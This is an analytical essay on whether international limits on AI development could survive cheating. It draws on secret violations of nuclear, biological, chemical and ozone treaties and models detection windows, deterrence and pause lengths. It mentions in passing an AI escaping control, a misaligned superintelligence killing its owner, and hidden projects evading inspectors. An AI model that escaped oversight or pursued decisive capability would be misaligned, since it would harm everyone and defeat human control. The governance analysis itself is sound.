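Some sites in space are more valuable than others, which could set off a race for them long before anyone builds chips there. A 2016 paper by Martin Elvis, Tony Milligan and Alanna Krolikowski examined the "peaks of eternal light", ridges near the lunar poles that get sunlight almost all the time and cover only about one square kilometre altogether. A state could put a solar telescope on one of them and insist that nobody come near enough to disturb it. It would then hold the peak in practice without claiming sovereignty, which Article II forbids. The state could use the same excuse to keep inspectors away, since Article XII lets visitors in only with precautions against interfering with normal operations.

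Governments also disagree about how much Article II prohibits. A 2015 American law lets companies own what they extract in space, and the Artemis Accords, a set of principles the United States has promoted since 2020, state that extraction is not in itself a claim to territory. China and Russia have not signed them. The potential gains are enormous, since the Sun emits about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. Tom Davidson has argued that a country with a lead in AI might outgrow the rest of the world combined, partly by being first to use resources in space. Governments that believed this would have reason to hurry into space and to resist limits on the AI that would build industry there. The argument depends on machines that can reproduce themselves quickly, so it is as speculative as the lunar factory.

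Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, makes the most sustained case against space expansion in *Dark Skies* (2020). He argues that settling other worlds would make disasters more likely, whereas supporters such as Musk usually say it would protect humanity from a disaster on Earth. A civilisation that could move asteroids away from Earth could also aim them at it. Settlements on different worlds would grow apart and might eventually become independent and hostile. A ban on a dangerous technology would then have to hold on every one of them, even though distance would make inspection slow and enforcement could come close to war. Deudney would keep the uses of space that help people on Earth, such as monitoring the environment and verifying arms control, and give up colonisation and large-scale military expansion.

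Émile Torres argued in 2018 that distance would keep any central authority from maintaining peace among space colonies, leaving them in constant fear of attack. The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied that humanity has no other long-term option, because Earth will eventually become uninhabitable. This answers the case for never leaving, but it is a weak reason to hurry, because Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years.

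Deudney's argument fits AI only in part. It mostly concerns human settlements that develop their own politics over generations. A robotic computing site would have no population to rebel, and its owner might still live in a country that could arrest him. But it could also grow much faster than a colony, and its builders would not have to keep anyone alive. The point about distance applies to both colonies and computing sites, and is a reason to settle the rules while everything in space still depends on launches from Earth. Governments and companies are moving towards expansion. The head of NASA has urged the United States to compete with China in orbital computing, and the draft filing that Reuters saw lists "lunar, and interplanetary industrialization" among SpaceX's initiatives.

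## How earlier global bans coped with leaks

Four treaties try to keep a dangerous weapon or substance out of nearly every country: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. Governments or companies have secretly violated all four. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) cites these treaties as precedents for an AI treaty, to show that such bans are possible, not that this one would be easy.

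The table lists some of the best-known violations. Most starting dates are approximate, and the Soviet programme is counted from 1975, when the convention took effect.

| Violation | Start | Exposure | Years hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, uranium enrichment | 1981 | 1991 | 10 | A lost war, inspections, a defector |
| Iran, first enrichment programme | 1985 | 2002 | 17 | An exile group |
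| A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling | 1987 | 2003 | 16 | Intelligence agencies, a seized cargo |
| Syria, nuclear reactor | 2001 | 2007 | 6 | Israeli intelligence |
| Iran, Fordow enrichment plant | 2006 | 2009 | 3 | Western intelligence |
| Soviet Union, biological weapons | 1975 | 1989 | 14 | A defector |
| Syria, leftover chemical weapons | 2013 | 2017 | 4 | A sarin attack |
| CFC-11, largely from eastern China | 2013 | 2018 | 5 | Air measurements |

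Half of these violations stayed hidden for ten years or more. The real record is probably worse, because undiscovered violations can't be counted. Most of these violations lasted long enough for even 16 H100s to finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take them five years.

### Nuclear weapons

The NPT took effect in 1970 and has about 190 members. It allows five of them (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) to keep nuclear weapons. The others promise not to acquire any, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined, cheated and announced in 2003 that it was leaving. All four have built nuclear weapons, which makes nine nuclear-armed states. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that the nine had 12,187 warheads in January 2026.

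Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty throughout its secret nuclear programme. In the 1980s inspectors checked only the material a government had declared. They regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear site and found nothing wrong, while Iraqi engineers worked on enriching uranium in buildings the inspectors did not enter. Their method, which used giant magnets, was one the United States had dropped in the 1940s as inefficient, and few people outside Iraq were looking for it. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere, and a defector helped them understand what they were seeing. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors access to undeclared sites and lets them take dust samples.

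Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's enrichment programme, sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The NPT bound all three buyers but not Pakistan. British and American intelligence agencies watched the network for several years before acting. In October 2003 they arranged for a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya to be stopped, and Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later. The IAEA reported in 2008 that much of the network's sensitive information existed in electronic form, which made it easier to pass on, and nobody knows how many copies remain.

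Syria used false walls to hide the shape of its reactor. Underground pipes brought cooling water from the Euphrates, so no cooling tower was visible to satellites. Israel obtained photographs of the interior and bombed the building in September 2007. Syria cleared the site and put up a new building, but inspectors who took samples there the next year still found particles of processed uranium.

In Iran, inspectors have lost track of material they had once measured. Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Enriched further, this could be enough for up to ten weapons, according to the IAEA estimate in La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). On 12 June, Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors were due there the next day,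 when the bombing began, Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*.

In September 2026, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran refuses to readmit inspectors to the damaged sites until the war that began in February 2026 has definitively ended. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* reports that Russia and China joined Iran in stating that full inspections would have to wait until attacks and threats ended.

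Yudkowsky and Soares cite the June 2025 strike as a precedent for enforcing an AI ban, but its results so far are mixed. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council in October that his agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities. The strike therefore seems to have set back the known plants. But it also ended most inspections, and the agency cannot say where the uranium is.

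The NPT has nevertheless survived, and nuclear weapons have spread much less than people once feared. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. South Africa, which had built six bombs outside the treaty, dismantled them, joined in 1991 and let inspectors check its records. The treaty is only part of the reason nuclear weapons spread so little, because many governments also had powerful allies or decided that a bomb was not worth building.

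### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development and possession of biological weapons but provides no inspectors. Nearly every state has joined, though Israel has never signed and Egypt has signed but not ratified. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention, then greatly expanded its own weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

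The first strong clue came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the laboratories, defected to Britain and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. In 1994 a team of American and Russian scientists showed that most of the Sverdlovsk victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the site.

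The Soviet case is discouraging for anyone who relies on whistleblowers. In the earlier example, a covert AI project with 500 people had a 92% chance of exposure each year. Suppose the Soviet programme had 20,000 employees on average and one of them exposed it after 14 years. That is one report for every 280,000 years of employment, and at that rate a project with 500 people would have about a 0.2% chance of exposure each year. This estimate is crude because it rests on one case, and the Soviet Union had closed borders and harsh punishments. But a government hiding an AI project would also choose its staff carefully and restrict their travel.

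The convention survived the scandal without becoming much stronger. Talks about adding inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. The US government still accuses Russia and North Korea of having offensive biological weapons programmes.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed, and Israel has signed but not ratified. Unlike the biological convention, it has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

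Syria stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention until 2013, when a sarin attack at Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. The Syrian government then joined and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but it kept some back. From 2014, inspectors noticed gaps in its declaration. In April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators blamed the government. Impurities in samples from the attack matched the ingredients Syria had handed over. Investigators also attributed several chlorine attacks to government forces, and no treaty could remove chlorine from a country because ordinary industry depends on it.

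Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. After Assad fell, inspectors said that more than 100 sites might have been part of his chemical weapons programme. He had declared 27. In all those years no member requested a challenge inspection, in Syria or anywhere else. A government that requests one may have to reveal what its spies know, and it loses credibility if the inspectors find nothing.

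### A banned gas in the air

Every country belongs to the Montreal Protocol, so a violator can't move to a country outside it. Members agreed to stop producing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy ozone, by 2010. Manufacturers had used one of these gases, CFC-11, to make insulating foam. The gas still leaks from old foam and cooling equipment, and scientists expected the leakage to shrink as less of it remained there.

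Global emissions of CFC-11 rose after 2012, although reported production had been close to zero since 2006. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) calculated that emissions averaged 54,000 tonnes a year from 2002 to 2012 and 67,000 from 2014 to 2016, an increase of about 13,000 tonnes a year, with an uncertainty of 5,000.

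Montzka and colleagues noticed the rise in emissions because the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling only about half as fast as before. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by half, which suggested a source in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, autumn air that carried other industrial gases from eastern Asia also carried extra CFC-11, which it had not done before 2013. They warned that changes in atmospheric circulation might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions.

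Their paper appeared in May 2018, about five years after the rise began. In July, the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Blowing It* (2018) presented evidence that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces were using the gas. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, then traced part of the rise with measurements from South Korea and Japan. They used weather data to simulate how pollution travels, as Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* explains. Eastern China emitted 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This increase was at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. They could not locate the rest because many regions have too few monitoring stations.

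Inspectors found far less. In 2018, China inspected 1,172 companies and found ten small operations that used CFC-11, along with 29.9 tonnes of illegal gas, according to *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2025). Yet global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes in one year, to 52,000 tonnes in 2019, close to their level before the rise. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) identifies stricter enforcement in China and elsewhere as the likely cause. The fall came too early for the pandemic to explain it.

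Illegal production was larger than the resulting emissions, because foam releases the gas slowly. Montzka and colleagues estimate that 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes were produced illegally each year between 2013 and 2018. Between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of this may have remained in foam at the start of 2020 and will leak for many years. But if production stays low, this will add less than 2.5% to the chlorine that other gases put into the atmosphere.

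Liu and colleagues think other researchers have overestimated the illegal production. In their model, old products alone could have released 43,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2018, and possibly as much as 56,000. The upper figure is much closer to the 69,000 tonnes, give or take 10,000, that Montzka and colleagues derived from air measurements. Old products are a less convincing explanation for the sudden fall in 2019, because factory inspections don't stop existing foam from leaking.

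Legal emissions may now be a bigger problem. The Montreal Protocol lets companies make ozone-depleting chemicals as raw materials for other products, on the assumption that very little escapes. Reimann and colleagues project that 3.6% of production will escape, seven times the earlier estimate of 0.5%. This could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*. An AI limit that exempted narrow applications, or the running of finished models, could fail in the same way without anyone breaking a rule.

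### How much harm one violation can do

These treaties could withstand violations partly because each violation did limited harm. The extra CFC-11 has done little lasting damage to the ozone layer. Assad's sarin killed many people but did not protect him from the countries that wanted to punish him.

The Soviet and North Korean cases are less reassuring. Soviet laboratories had pathogens that could have killed millions of people, and North Korea has nuclear weapons. The harm stayed limited because neither government used what it had built. Both had strong reasons not to, since their enemies could retaliate and an epidemic could have spread back to the Soviet population.

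An AI violator may not have the same reasons. Herd argues that a project that gets far enough ahead no longer has to fear retaliation. If its AI were misaligned, simply building the system could also lead to disaster, even if the owner never meant to use it against anyone.

Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Scher points out that a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner too. That would deter only leaders who believed it, and he acknowledges that the world does not yet agree on the danger of AI as it does on the danger of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

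Not every violation of AI restrictions would be catastrophic. A slow project would do little harm in its early years, much like a uranium plant that has not yet produced enough for a bomb. The danger is that outsiders might not know how far the project had got, especially if its progress accelerated near the end.

### What a hidden project leaves behind

CFC-11 stays in the atmosphere for about half a century and spreads around the world. Scientists could therefore measure the combined output of all factories, including those nobody had found. Uranium work leaves particles that inspectors can identify years later, and sarin leaves impurities that can link it to a particular production process.

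Computers leave no comparable trace. A data centre gives off the same heat whether its chips are forecasting the weather or training a forbidden model, and the heat stops when the owner switches them off. A small site also wouldn't stand out in any worldwide measurement. The unexpected CFC-11 raised global emissions of the gas by about a quarter, whereas a site with 1,000 H100s uses about a megawatt, roughly one part in 3.5 million of the world's electricity supply.

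Scher also thinks AI research looks harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes, because its only inputs with a notable physical presence are chips and data centres.

An inventory would not reveal that someone had copied an AI model, because the original stays where it was. The IAEA, by contrast, knows how much enriched uranium it has lost sight of, because it measured the stock beforehand. The nearest nuclear equivalent to a copied model is the Khan network's electronic files, and governments have never been able to confirm that they recovered them all.

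The Soviet biological weapons programme was nearly as hard to detect from outside as a small AI project would be, but an accident and a defector exposed it. Such a project might have neither, because its work would not normally poison people nearby and AI could replace most of the employees who might defect.

### Reversing a violation

Most violators in the table eventually had to give something up. Inspectors destroyed Iraq's enrichment equipment, Libya sent its centrifuge parts to the United States, and CFC-11 emissions returned to roughly their earlier level less than two years after scientists reported the rise. Threats were less reliable. Assad joined the Chemical Weapons Convention to avoid American air strikes but used sarin again within four years.

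Knowledge was much harder to take back. Iraqi engineers still knew how to enrich uranium, and Soviet scientists still knew how to grow anthrax for weapons. Governments could tolerate this in the nuclear case because a weapon design is useless without enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either requires large, specialised plants.

A trained AI model is more than a design, because anyone who has its weights and enough chips can run it immediately, without repeating the training. Governments that found a hidden site could seize its chips, but they could never be sure they had deleted every copy of its model. The next violator might then start with everything the first one had achieved. Scher makes the related point that research secrets are hard to protect because they are often small pieces of information.

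Whether such a leak would be irreversible depends on how many chips the model needs. If it needs thousands, governments can still control the hardware, much as they control the material for bombs, but if 16 are enough, controlling it offers little protection.

### The case for an imperfect ban

The same history also supports a more hopeful view, because advanced chips are harder to make than anything else these treaties restrict. Scher speculatively estimates that about three factories make all the world's processors for AI chips. By comparison, many countries have uranium, chlorine is a common industrial chemical, and a small sample of bacteria can grow into a large stock. Iraq could build its enrichment magnets largely at home, but no country can currently make the most advanced AI chips without foreign help.

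Large AI projects, which also need a great deal of power, may therefore be easier to control than nuclear programmes. But a project with a few dozen chips is more like a biological weapons laboratory, which can fit in an ordinary building and whose equipment nearly all has legitimate uses. The nuclear precedent is encouraging only while dangerous AI research needs large sites.

Imperfect bans have also led to long delays. The NPT has lasted 56 years even though four nuclear-armed states are outside its rules and several states bound by them have cheated, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. A delay that long would be enough even for the MIRI draft, which plans for a halt of decades.

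The earlier regimes also improved after they failed. Iraq's deception led to the Additional Protocol, and the CFC-11 scandal led to stricter enforcement. But improvement can be slow. In July 2026, eight years after scientists reported the rise in CFC-11, governments were still discussing how to expand regional air monitoring, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). An AI treaty could also be improved after failures, but only if the first serious ones were not decisive.

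Much more money would also be at stake. Governments own the world's nuclear weapons, whereas private companies do most AI development. Scher puts the CFC market at about $10 billion at the time of the Montreal Protocol. Nvidia's sales alone were about $130 billion in the year to January 2025, 13 times as much. Scher compares the CFC market with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion in 2025, which exaggerates the difference because it sets a product's market against the value of a whole company.

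Earlier bans also compensated those who complied. Chemical companies that stopped making CFCs could sell substitutes, and the NPT promises its members access to civilian nuclear technology. The MIRI draft would let people keep using existing AI systems and developing narrow applications, but these would earn investors only part of what they hope to make from more capable AI.

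## How complete a lasting regime must be

A limit on recursive self-improvement can survive violations, but only if others stop each violator before it reaches a decisive capability. Whether they do depends on how often people try, how quickly others find and stop them, and how long the limit has to last. Nobody has good figures for any of these, so most of the numbers in the following calculations are illustrative. The calculations show which assumptions matter most, but they do not predict how long a real regime would last.

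### Small risks over many years

A venue is any place or legal setting where someone could do restricted work, such as a hidden site, a non-party state or an orbital platform. Suppose there are N venues and each has a yearly chance p of a successful violation, independent of the other venues and of earlier years. The chance that the regime survives T years is

(1 − p)^(N × T)

The table gives this chance for 20 venues.

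| Yearly chance of success at each venue | 5 years | 10 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 13% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 98% | 90% |
| 0.005% | 99.5% | 99% | 95% |

A 95% chance of lasting 50 years therefore requires a p of about 0.005% a year, or one successful violation per venue every 20,000 years. This is less demanding than it sounds, because p is the chance that someone tries multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. If someone tried at a given venue about once in 50 years and the regime stopped 95% of attempts, p would be 0.1% a year.

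Secret nuclear programmes give a rough idea of how often governments might try to evade the restrictions. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) assumes that ten states each have a 0.5% chance of starting one in a given year, or about 5% a year in total. Counting the secret programmes discovered between 1991 and 2024 gives a higher rate, 11% a year. If governments started forbidden AI projects equally often, a regime would face an average of 2.5 to 5.5 attempts in 50 years. It would have to stop 98% to 99% of them to have a 95% chance of surviving. To have the same chance over ten years, it would have to stop 90% to 95%. But an AI project could be much cheaper than a bomb programme, so more governments and companies might try.

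In Plan A, a detailed scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the United States and China agree on joint limits in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and resume in 2040. The group estimates a less than 10% chance that a covert project would both stay hidden and progress fast enough, and concludes that it would not be worth starting one. A reader objected that these odds might not deter China, because the agreement would slow the United States whether or not the secret project succeeded.

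The calculation also assumes that the venues fail independently. If they always failed together, 20 venues would behave like one, and a p of 0.1% would give a 95% chance of lasting 50 years instead of 37%. Correlation helps here because the same number of failures falls in fewer years. But guarding each venue separately may still not be enough, because one shock could open them all. A leaked method for training AI on little hardware would help violators everywhere, and a breakdown in relations between Washington and Beijing could end inspections everywhere. If there were a 0.5% chance each year of a shock that opened every venue, the chance of lasting 50 years could not exceed 78%, however well inspectors guarded the individual venues.

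Violators can also choose where to work. Suppose inspectors reduce p to 0.005% at 19 venues but leave it at 1% at the last one. The regime then has only a 58% chance of lasting 50 years, and less if violators move there from the other venues. Inspectors would gain more from improving the worst venue than from perfecting the others.

### Stopping a violator in time

A regime can tolerate a violation if

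time to detect + time to stop < time to decisive capability

Detection depends partly on luck, so a short average time to detection is not enough to show that a regime is safe. Let D be that average and w the time inspectors have, which is the time to decisive capability minus the time to stop the project. If the chance of discovery is the same every month, a violator escapes discovery long enough to succeed with probability e^(−w/D). When D equals w, more than a third of violators succeed.

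To compare venues, suppose that a project with a million H100s would need one year to reach a decisive capability, and that λ, the return on extra research effort in the earlier growth model, is 0.5. A project with a hundredth of the hardware then takes ten times as long. The distant site starts with 1,000 H100 equivalents and doubles its hardware every year. The times to detect and stop each project are invented, but they reflect the difficulties at each venue. For example, a satellite may keep working for five years if nobody can switch it off.

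| Venue | H100 equivalents | Average time to detect | Time to stop | Time to decisive capability | Chance of success | Chance if progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small hidden site | 1,000 | 10 years | 1 month | 32 years | 4% | 73% |
| Large non-party state | 100,000 | 1 month | 2 years | 3.2 years | Under 0.1% | 100% |
| Orbital platform | 1,000 | 2 years | 5 years | 32 years | Under 0.1% | 100% |
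| Distant self-sustaining site | 1,000 at first | 2 years | 6 years | 7.2 years | 56% | 100% |

Whether the regime can stop a small hidden site depends almost entirely on detecting it. If someone started such a site every 20 years on average, the regime would have a 90% chance of lasting 50 years at the slower rate of progress but only a 16% chance at the faster one. Inspectors would have to find sites much sooner, or account for so many chips that few people could build a site.

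Better surveillance would do little about a non-party state, because the coalition already knows about the project. The coalition has to respond faster or keep chips out of the country beforehand. If it could stop the project in one month instead of two years, the project's chance of success at the faster rate would fall from 100% to 6%. The same change, perhaps achieved by persuading the operator's government to order a shutdown, would reduce the orbital platform's chance to 21%. The coalition would have to stop practically every project to build a distant self-sustaining site before it left Earth, because by the time a mission reached the site it could be too late. Nobody can build such a site yet, so a regime that lasted only a decade or so could probably ignore them.

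Governments could make the response faster by agreeing in advance on where data centres may be located. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests an international ban on putting them in bunkers or on submarines. The ban would help even if it did not make sites easier to find, because a coalition could disable an exposed building faster than a fortified one.

A coalition can also set the limit on AI low enough that violators would have more work left to do. *AI Breakout Time*, a September 2026 post on LessWrong, borrows this idea from the former nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. The post proposes a limit that would leave a skilled, well-funded team two to three years away from fully autonomous self-improvement or AI that could help someone carry out a biological attack. The margin is wide because work estimated to take three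 years might take only one. AI also speeds up its own development, so the later stages may take much less time than the early ones. The limit might therefore have to rule out some models that are harmless in themselves.

The author's instinct is that governments should destroy the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. They could instead allow better models but fewer chips, which might give a similar breakout time. If someone leaked a more efficient method, the authority would lower the permitted level again. However, destroying weights cannot set violators back further than the best model anyone can already download, and according to the post, open models are only six to eight months behind the leading closed ones.

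### A response window that shrinks

The time available to respond to a violation can shrink even while everyone complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one of them six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumed development on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. After a year of compliance it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7 months. The gap in AI capability would be the same, but both countries would have kept adding chips, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Inspectors could therefore keep a promise to find any violation within a year and still be too late. If the follower resumed after a year of compliance and inspectors found out ten months later, it would already have passed the leader's frozen level.

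The window is also shorter between more equal rivals. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up 4.4 months after the start. So an agreement between the United States and China might need faster inspections as China's chip industry improved.

A government may comply even if inspectors would probably miss a violation. Gan assigns illustrative values of 2.5 to cooperation, 3.2 to successful cheating and 1.0 to the race that follows when the other side catches the cheater and restarts its own programme. With these values, a 32% chance of being caught in time makes cheating no better than complying. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To reduce that to 5%, the two countries would need almost eight times as much monitoring, about 4.5 times the most they would both accept in this example. Deterrence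 therefore offers much less protection against a reckless or badly informed leader than against a government that weighs costs and benefits as the model assumes.

As the window shrinks, the monitoring needed for deterrence costs more. In Gan's example, it becomes too expensive after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this to about 32 months, and if the cost doubles, the two countries never reach an agreement. These results depend on invented values. Gan also counts being overtaken as a loss, although in the simulation the leader would still be the first to develop AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

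The threat to restart must also be believable. The dangers in Gan's game are milder than in the takeoff scenario it is based on, where a full-speed race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. At that level of risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a violation by racing, so the threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research has made a race less dangerous. A coalition that could disable the violator's site would not need to threaten a restart, but disabling the site might start a war.

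Slowing chip production would extend the window. It would also address a criticism by Tom Davidson in the AI Futures Project's suggestions for further work on *Plan A*. Davidson warns that the plan would let "dry tinder" accumulate, a large stock of computing power that countries could quickly redirect to AI research if the agreement collapsed. Dismantling existing chips and factories would go further. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild them, giving everyone else much more time to intervene. They chose a more permissive draft so that people could keep using existing AI safely.

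### Temporary and permanent limits

If a regime has the same risk of failure every year, however small, its chance of survival tends to zero. But the risk may change. Let r be the yearly risk at the start and d the continuous rate at which it falls. The chance of surviving T years is then

e^(−(r/d) × (1 − e^(−dT)))

If the risk starts at 2% and falls at 10% a year, the exponent never goes below −0.2, so the chance of survival levels off at about 82%. The table compares this with a constant risk and with one that rises at the same rate.

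| Yearly risk, starting at 2% | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls at 10% a year | 88% | 84% | 82% | 82% |
| Stays constant | 82% | 67% | 37% | 14% |
| Rises at 10% a year | 71% | 28% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

A permanent limit is therefore possible in principle, but only if the yearly risk of failure keeps falling fast enough. If the risk only halved each time the regime's age doubled, the chance of survival would still tend to zero, though very slowly. If the risk fell by 10% a year, it would have to start at about 0.5% for the regime to have a 95% chance of lasting forever.

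The risk could rise as better training methods reduce the number of chips a violator needs and cheaper launches make orbit another place to run them. A leaked model would raise it permanently. But inspectors may get more secure hardware, and chips that owners hid before the agreement will gradually fail. Progress in AI safety would reduce the harm from a leak, since a secret project would be less likely to lose control of its system, but it would not help against an owner who could control the system and meant to use it for conquest.

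A temporary limit needs less coverage mainly because it faces these risks for less time. To have a 95% chance of surviving, a regime can have a total risk of about 1.7% a year if it lasts three years, 0.5% if it lasts ten and 0.1% if it lasts fifty. A known end date also reduces the reward for cheating late. In Gan's example of a 36-month pause, a follower that broke the agreement after about month 32 could not catch up before the leader restarted.

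But a temporary limit is useful only if the world is safer when it ends. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes that restarting development carries what Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* calls step risk, the one-time danger of moving to a new situation. State risk, by contrast, accumulates for as long as a situation lasts. A longer pause reduces the danger of restarting by allowing more safety research, but it also leaves more time for leaks.

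Gan's simulation shows how this trade-off might look. A full-speed race has an 80% chance of catastrophe, which falls to 27% after a mutual pause of 12 months, 7% after 24, 2.3% after 36 and 1.5% after 48. The fourth year lowers the risk by only 0.8 percentage points, so it would be worth adding only if the chance of a disastrous leak during that year were smaller than that, even ignoring the other drawbacks of delay. These figures assume that the danger ends once one country completes the transition, perhaps because it can then protect everyone. If the other country's programme remains dangerous until that country completes the transition too, a 24-month pause still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

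Proposals differ on how long a pause should last. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write some of Plan A, gives three reasons in *Introducing Plan A* why the pause should achieve its purpose within a decade or two: agreements between rivals tend to collapse, a hidden project could eventually succeed, and cheaper training could put dangerous AI within reach of a university-sized cluster. But the plan has no firm deadline. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, report that the pause could continue indefinitely if nobody had solved alignment. In the worst case, a regime designed for a few years would have to last for decades.

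Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the danger substantially but might also be too short, so they would prepare for a long one. Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, argues for an indefinite cap on the computing power used to train and run AI, which humanity could lift once it judged more capable systems to be safe, preferably with proof. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive today and often favours moving quickly to AGI, then pausing briefly before full deployment. A brief pause would give violators little time, but it would begin when AI was already very capable, so they might need little further progress to build a dangerous system.

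### Which gaps a regime could tolerate

Plan A would deliberately accept a gap in coverage. The AI Futures Project expects the United States and China to find 98.5% of existing chips, and calculates that a project with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. 1.5% of today's stock would be about 300,000 H100 equivalents, which could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two hours. The MIRI draft prohibits a run of that size.

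The two proposals define failure differently. The MIRI draft's ceiling is low enough that a hidden cluster could exceed it almost immediately while still far from a decisive capability. Under Plan A, the hidden project would compete with very advanced lawful AI that had far more hardware. By the earlier growth formula, a project with 1.5% of the compute would take 8 times as long to make the same progress if λ is 0.5, and 67 times as long if λ is 1. "More than a decade" is therefore plausible but far from certain. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project says that its team had differing intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain.

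The value of λ, which is unknown, could alone determine how complete a regime must be. In the comparison of venues, the hidden site with 1,000 H100s had a 4% chance of success with λ at 0.5. If λ is 1, the site needs 1,000 years and inspectors will almost certainly find it, even if progress becomes ten times as fast. If λ is 0.3, it needs only eight years and has a 46% chance of success. These figures still assume that a million H100s could reach a decisive capability in one year, which is just as uncertain.

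Near-total coverage is necessary if a few hundred or a few thousand chips are enough for rapid progress, inspectors usually take years to find them, and the limit has to last for generations. The case is even stronger if a successful project cannot be undone.

A regime can tolerate gaps if progress depends heavily on compute, or on large experiments that a small site cannot run. A coalition could then concentrate on large clusters and accept that some small ones would remain hidden, though it would still need to know when better methods had made the small ones dangerous. A decade-long pause with a fast response could also tolerate more violations than a permanent ban, if it produced enough safety research to make restarting acceptable. Under almost any assumptions, however, the coalition would need to address large states outside the agreement, because a single one could have more computing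 power than all the plausible small sites combined.

### An exemption for the enforcer

A coalition could probably find and stop violators faster if it kept more advanced AI than it allowed others to have. The AI could compare satellite images, sales records and intelligence reports, and perhaps disable a hidden project through its network. The moratorium that Herd hopes for would work this way. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, he also considers universal surveillance by loosely cooperating AGIs and the people who direct them. He does not know whether encryption could protect people's privacy under such a system.

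Exempting the enforcer from the limit would create new risks. Its AI might escape control, or its leaders might use it to dominate everyone else. Anyone who stole the model would also start much closer to a decisive capability than other violators. The exemption makes a regime safer only if it prevents more risk than it adds. In the example of 20 venues with a yearly risk of 0.1% each, suppose the enforcer's AI halves the risk at every venue. If that AI adds a yearly risk of 0.5%, the regime's chance of lasting 50 years rises from 37% to 47%. If it adds 2%, the chance falls to 22%.

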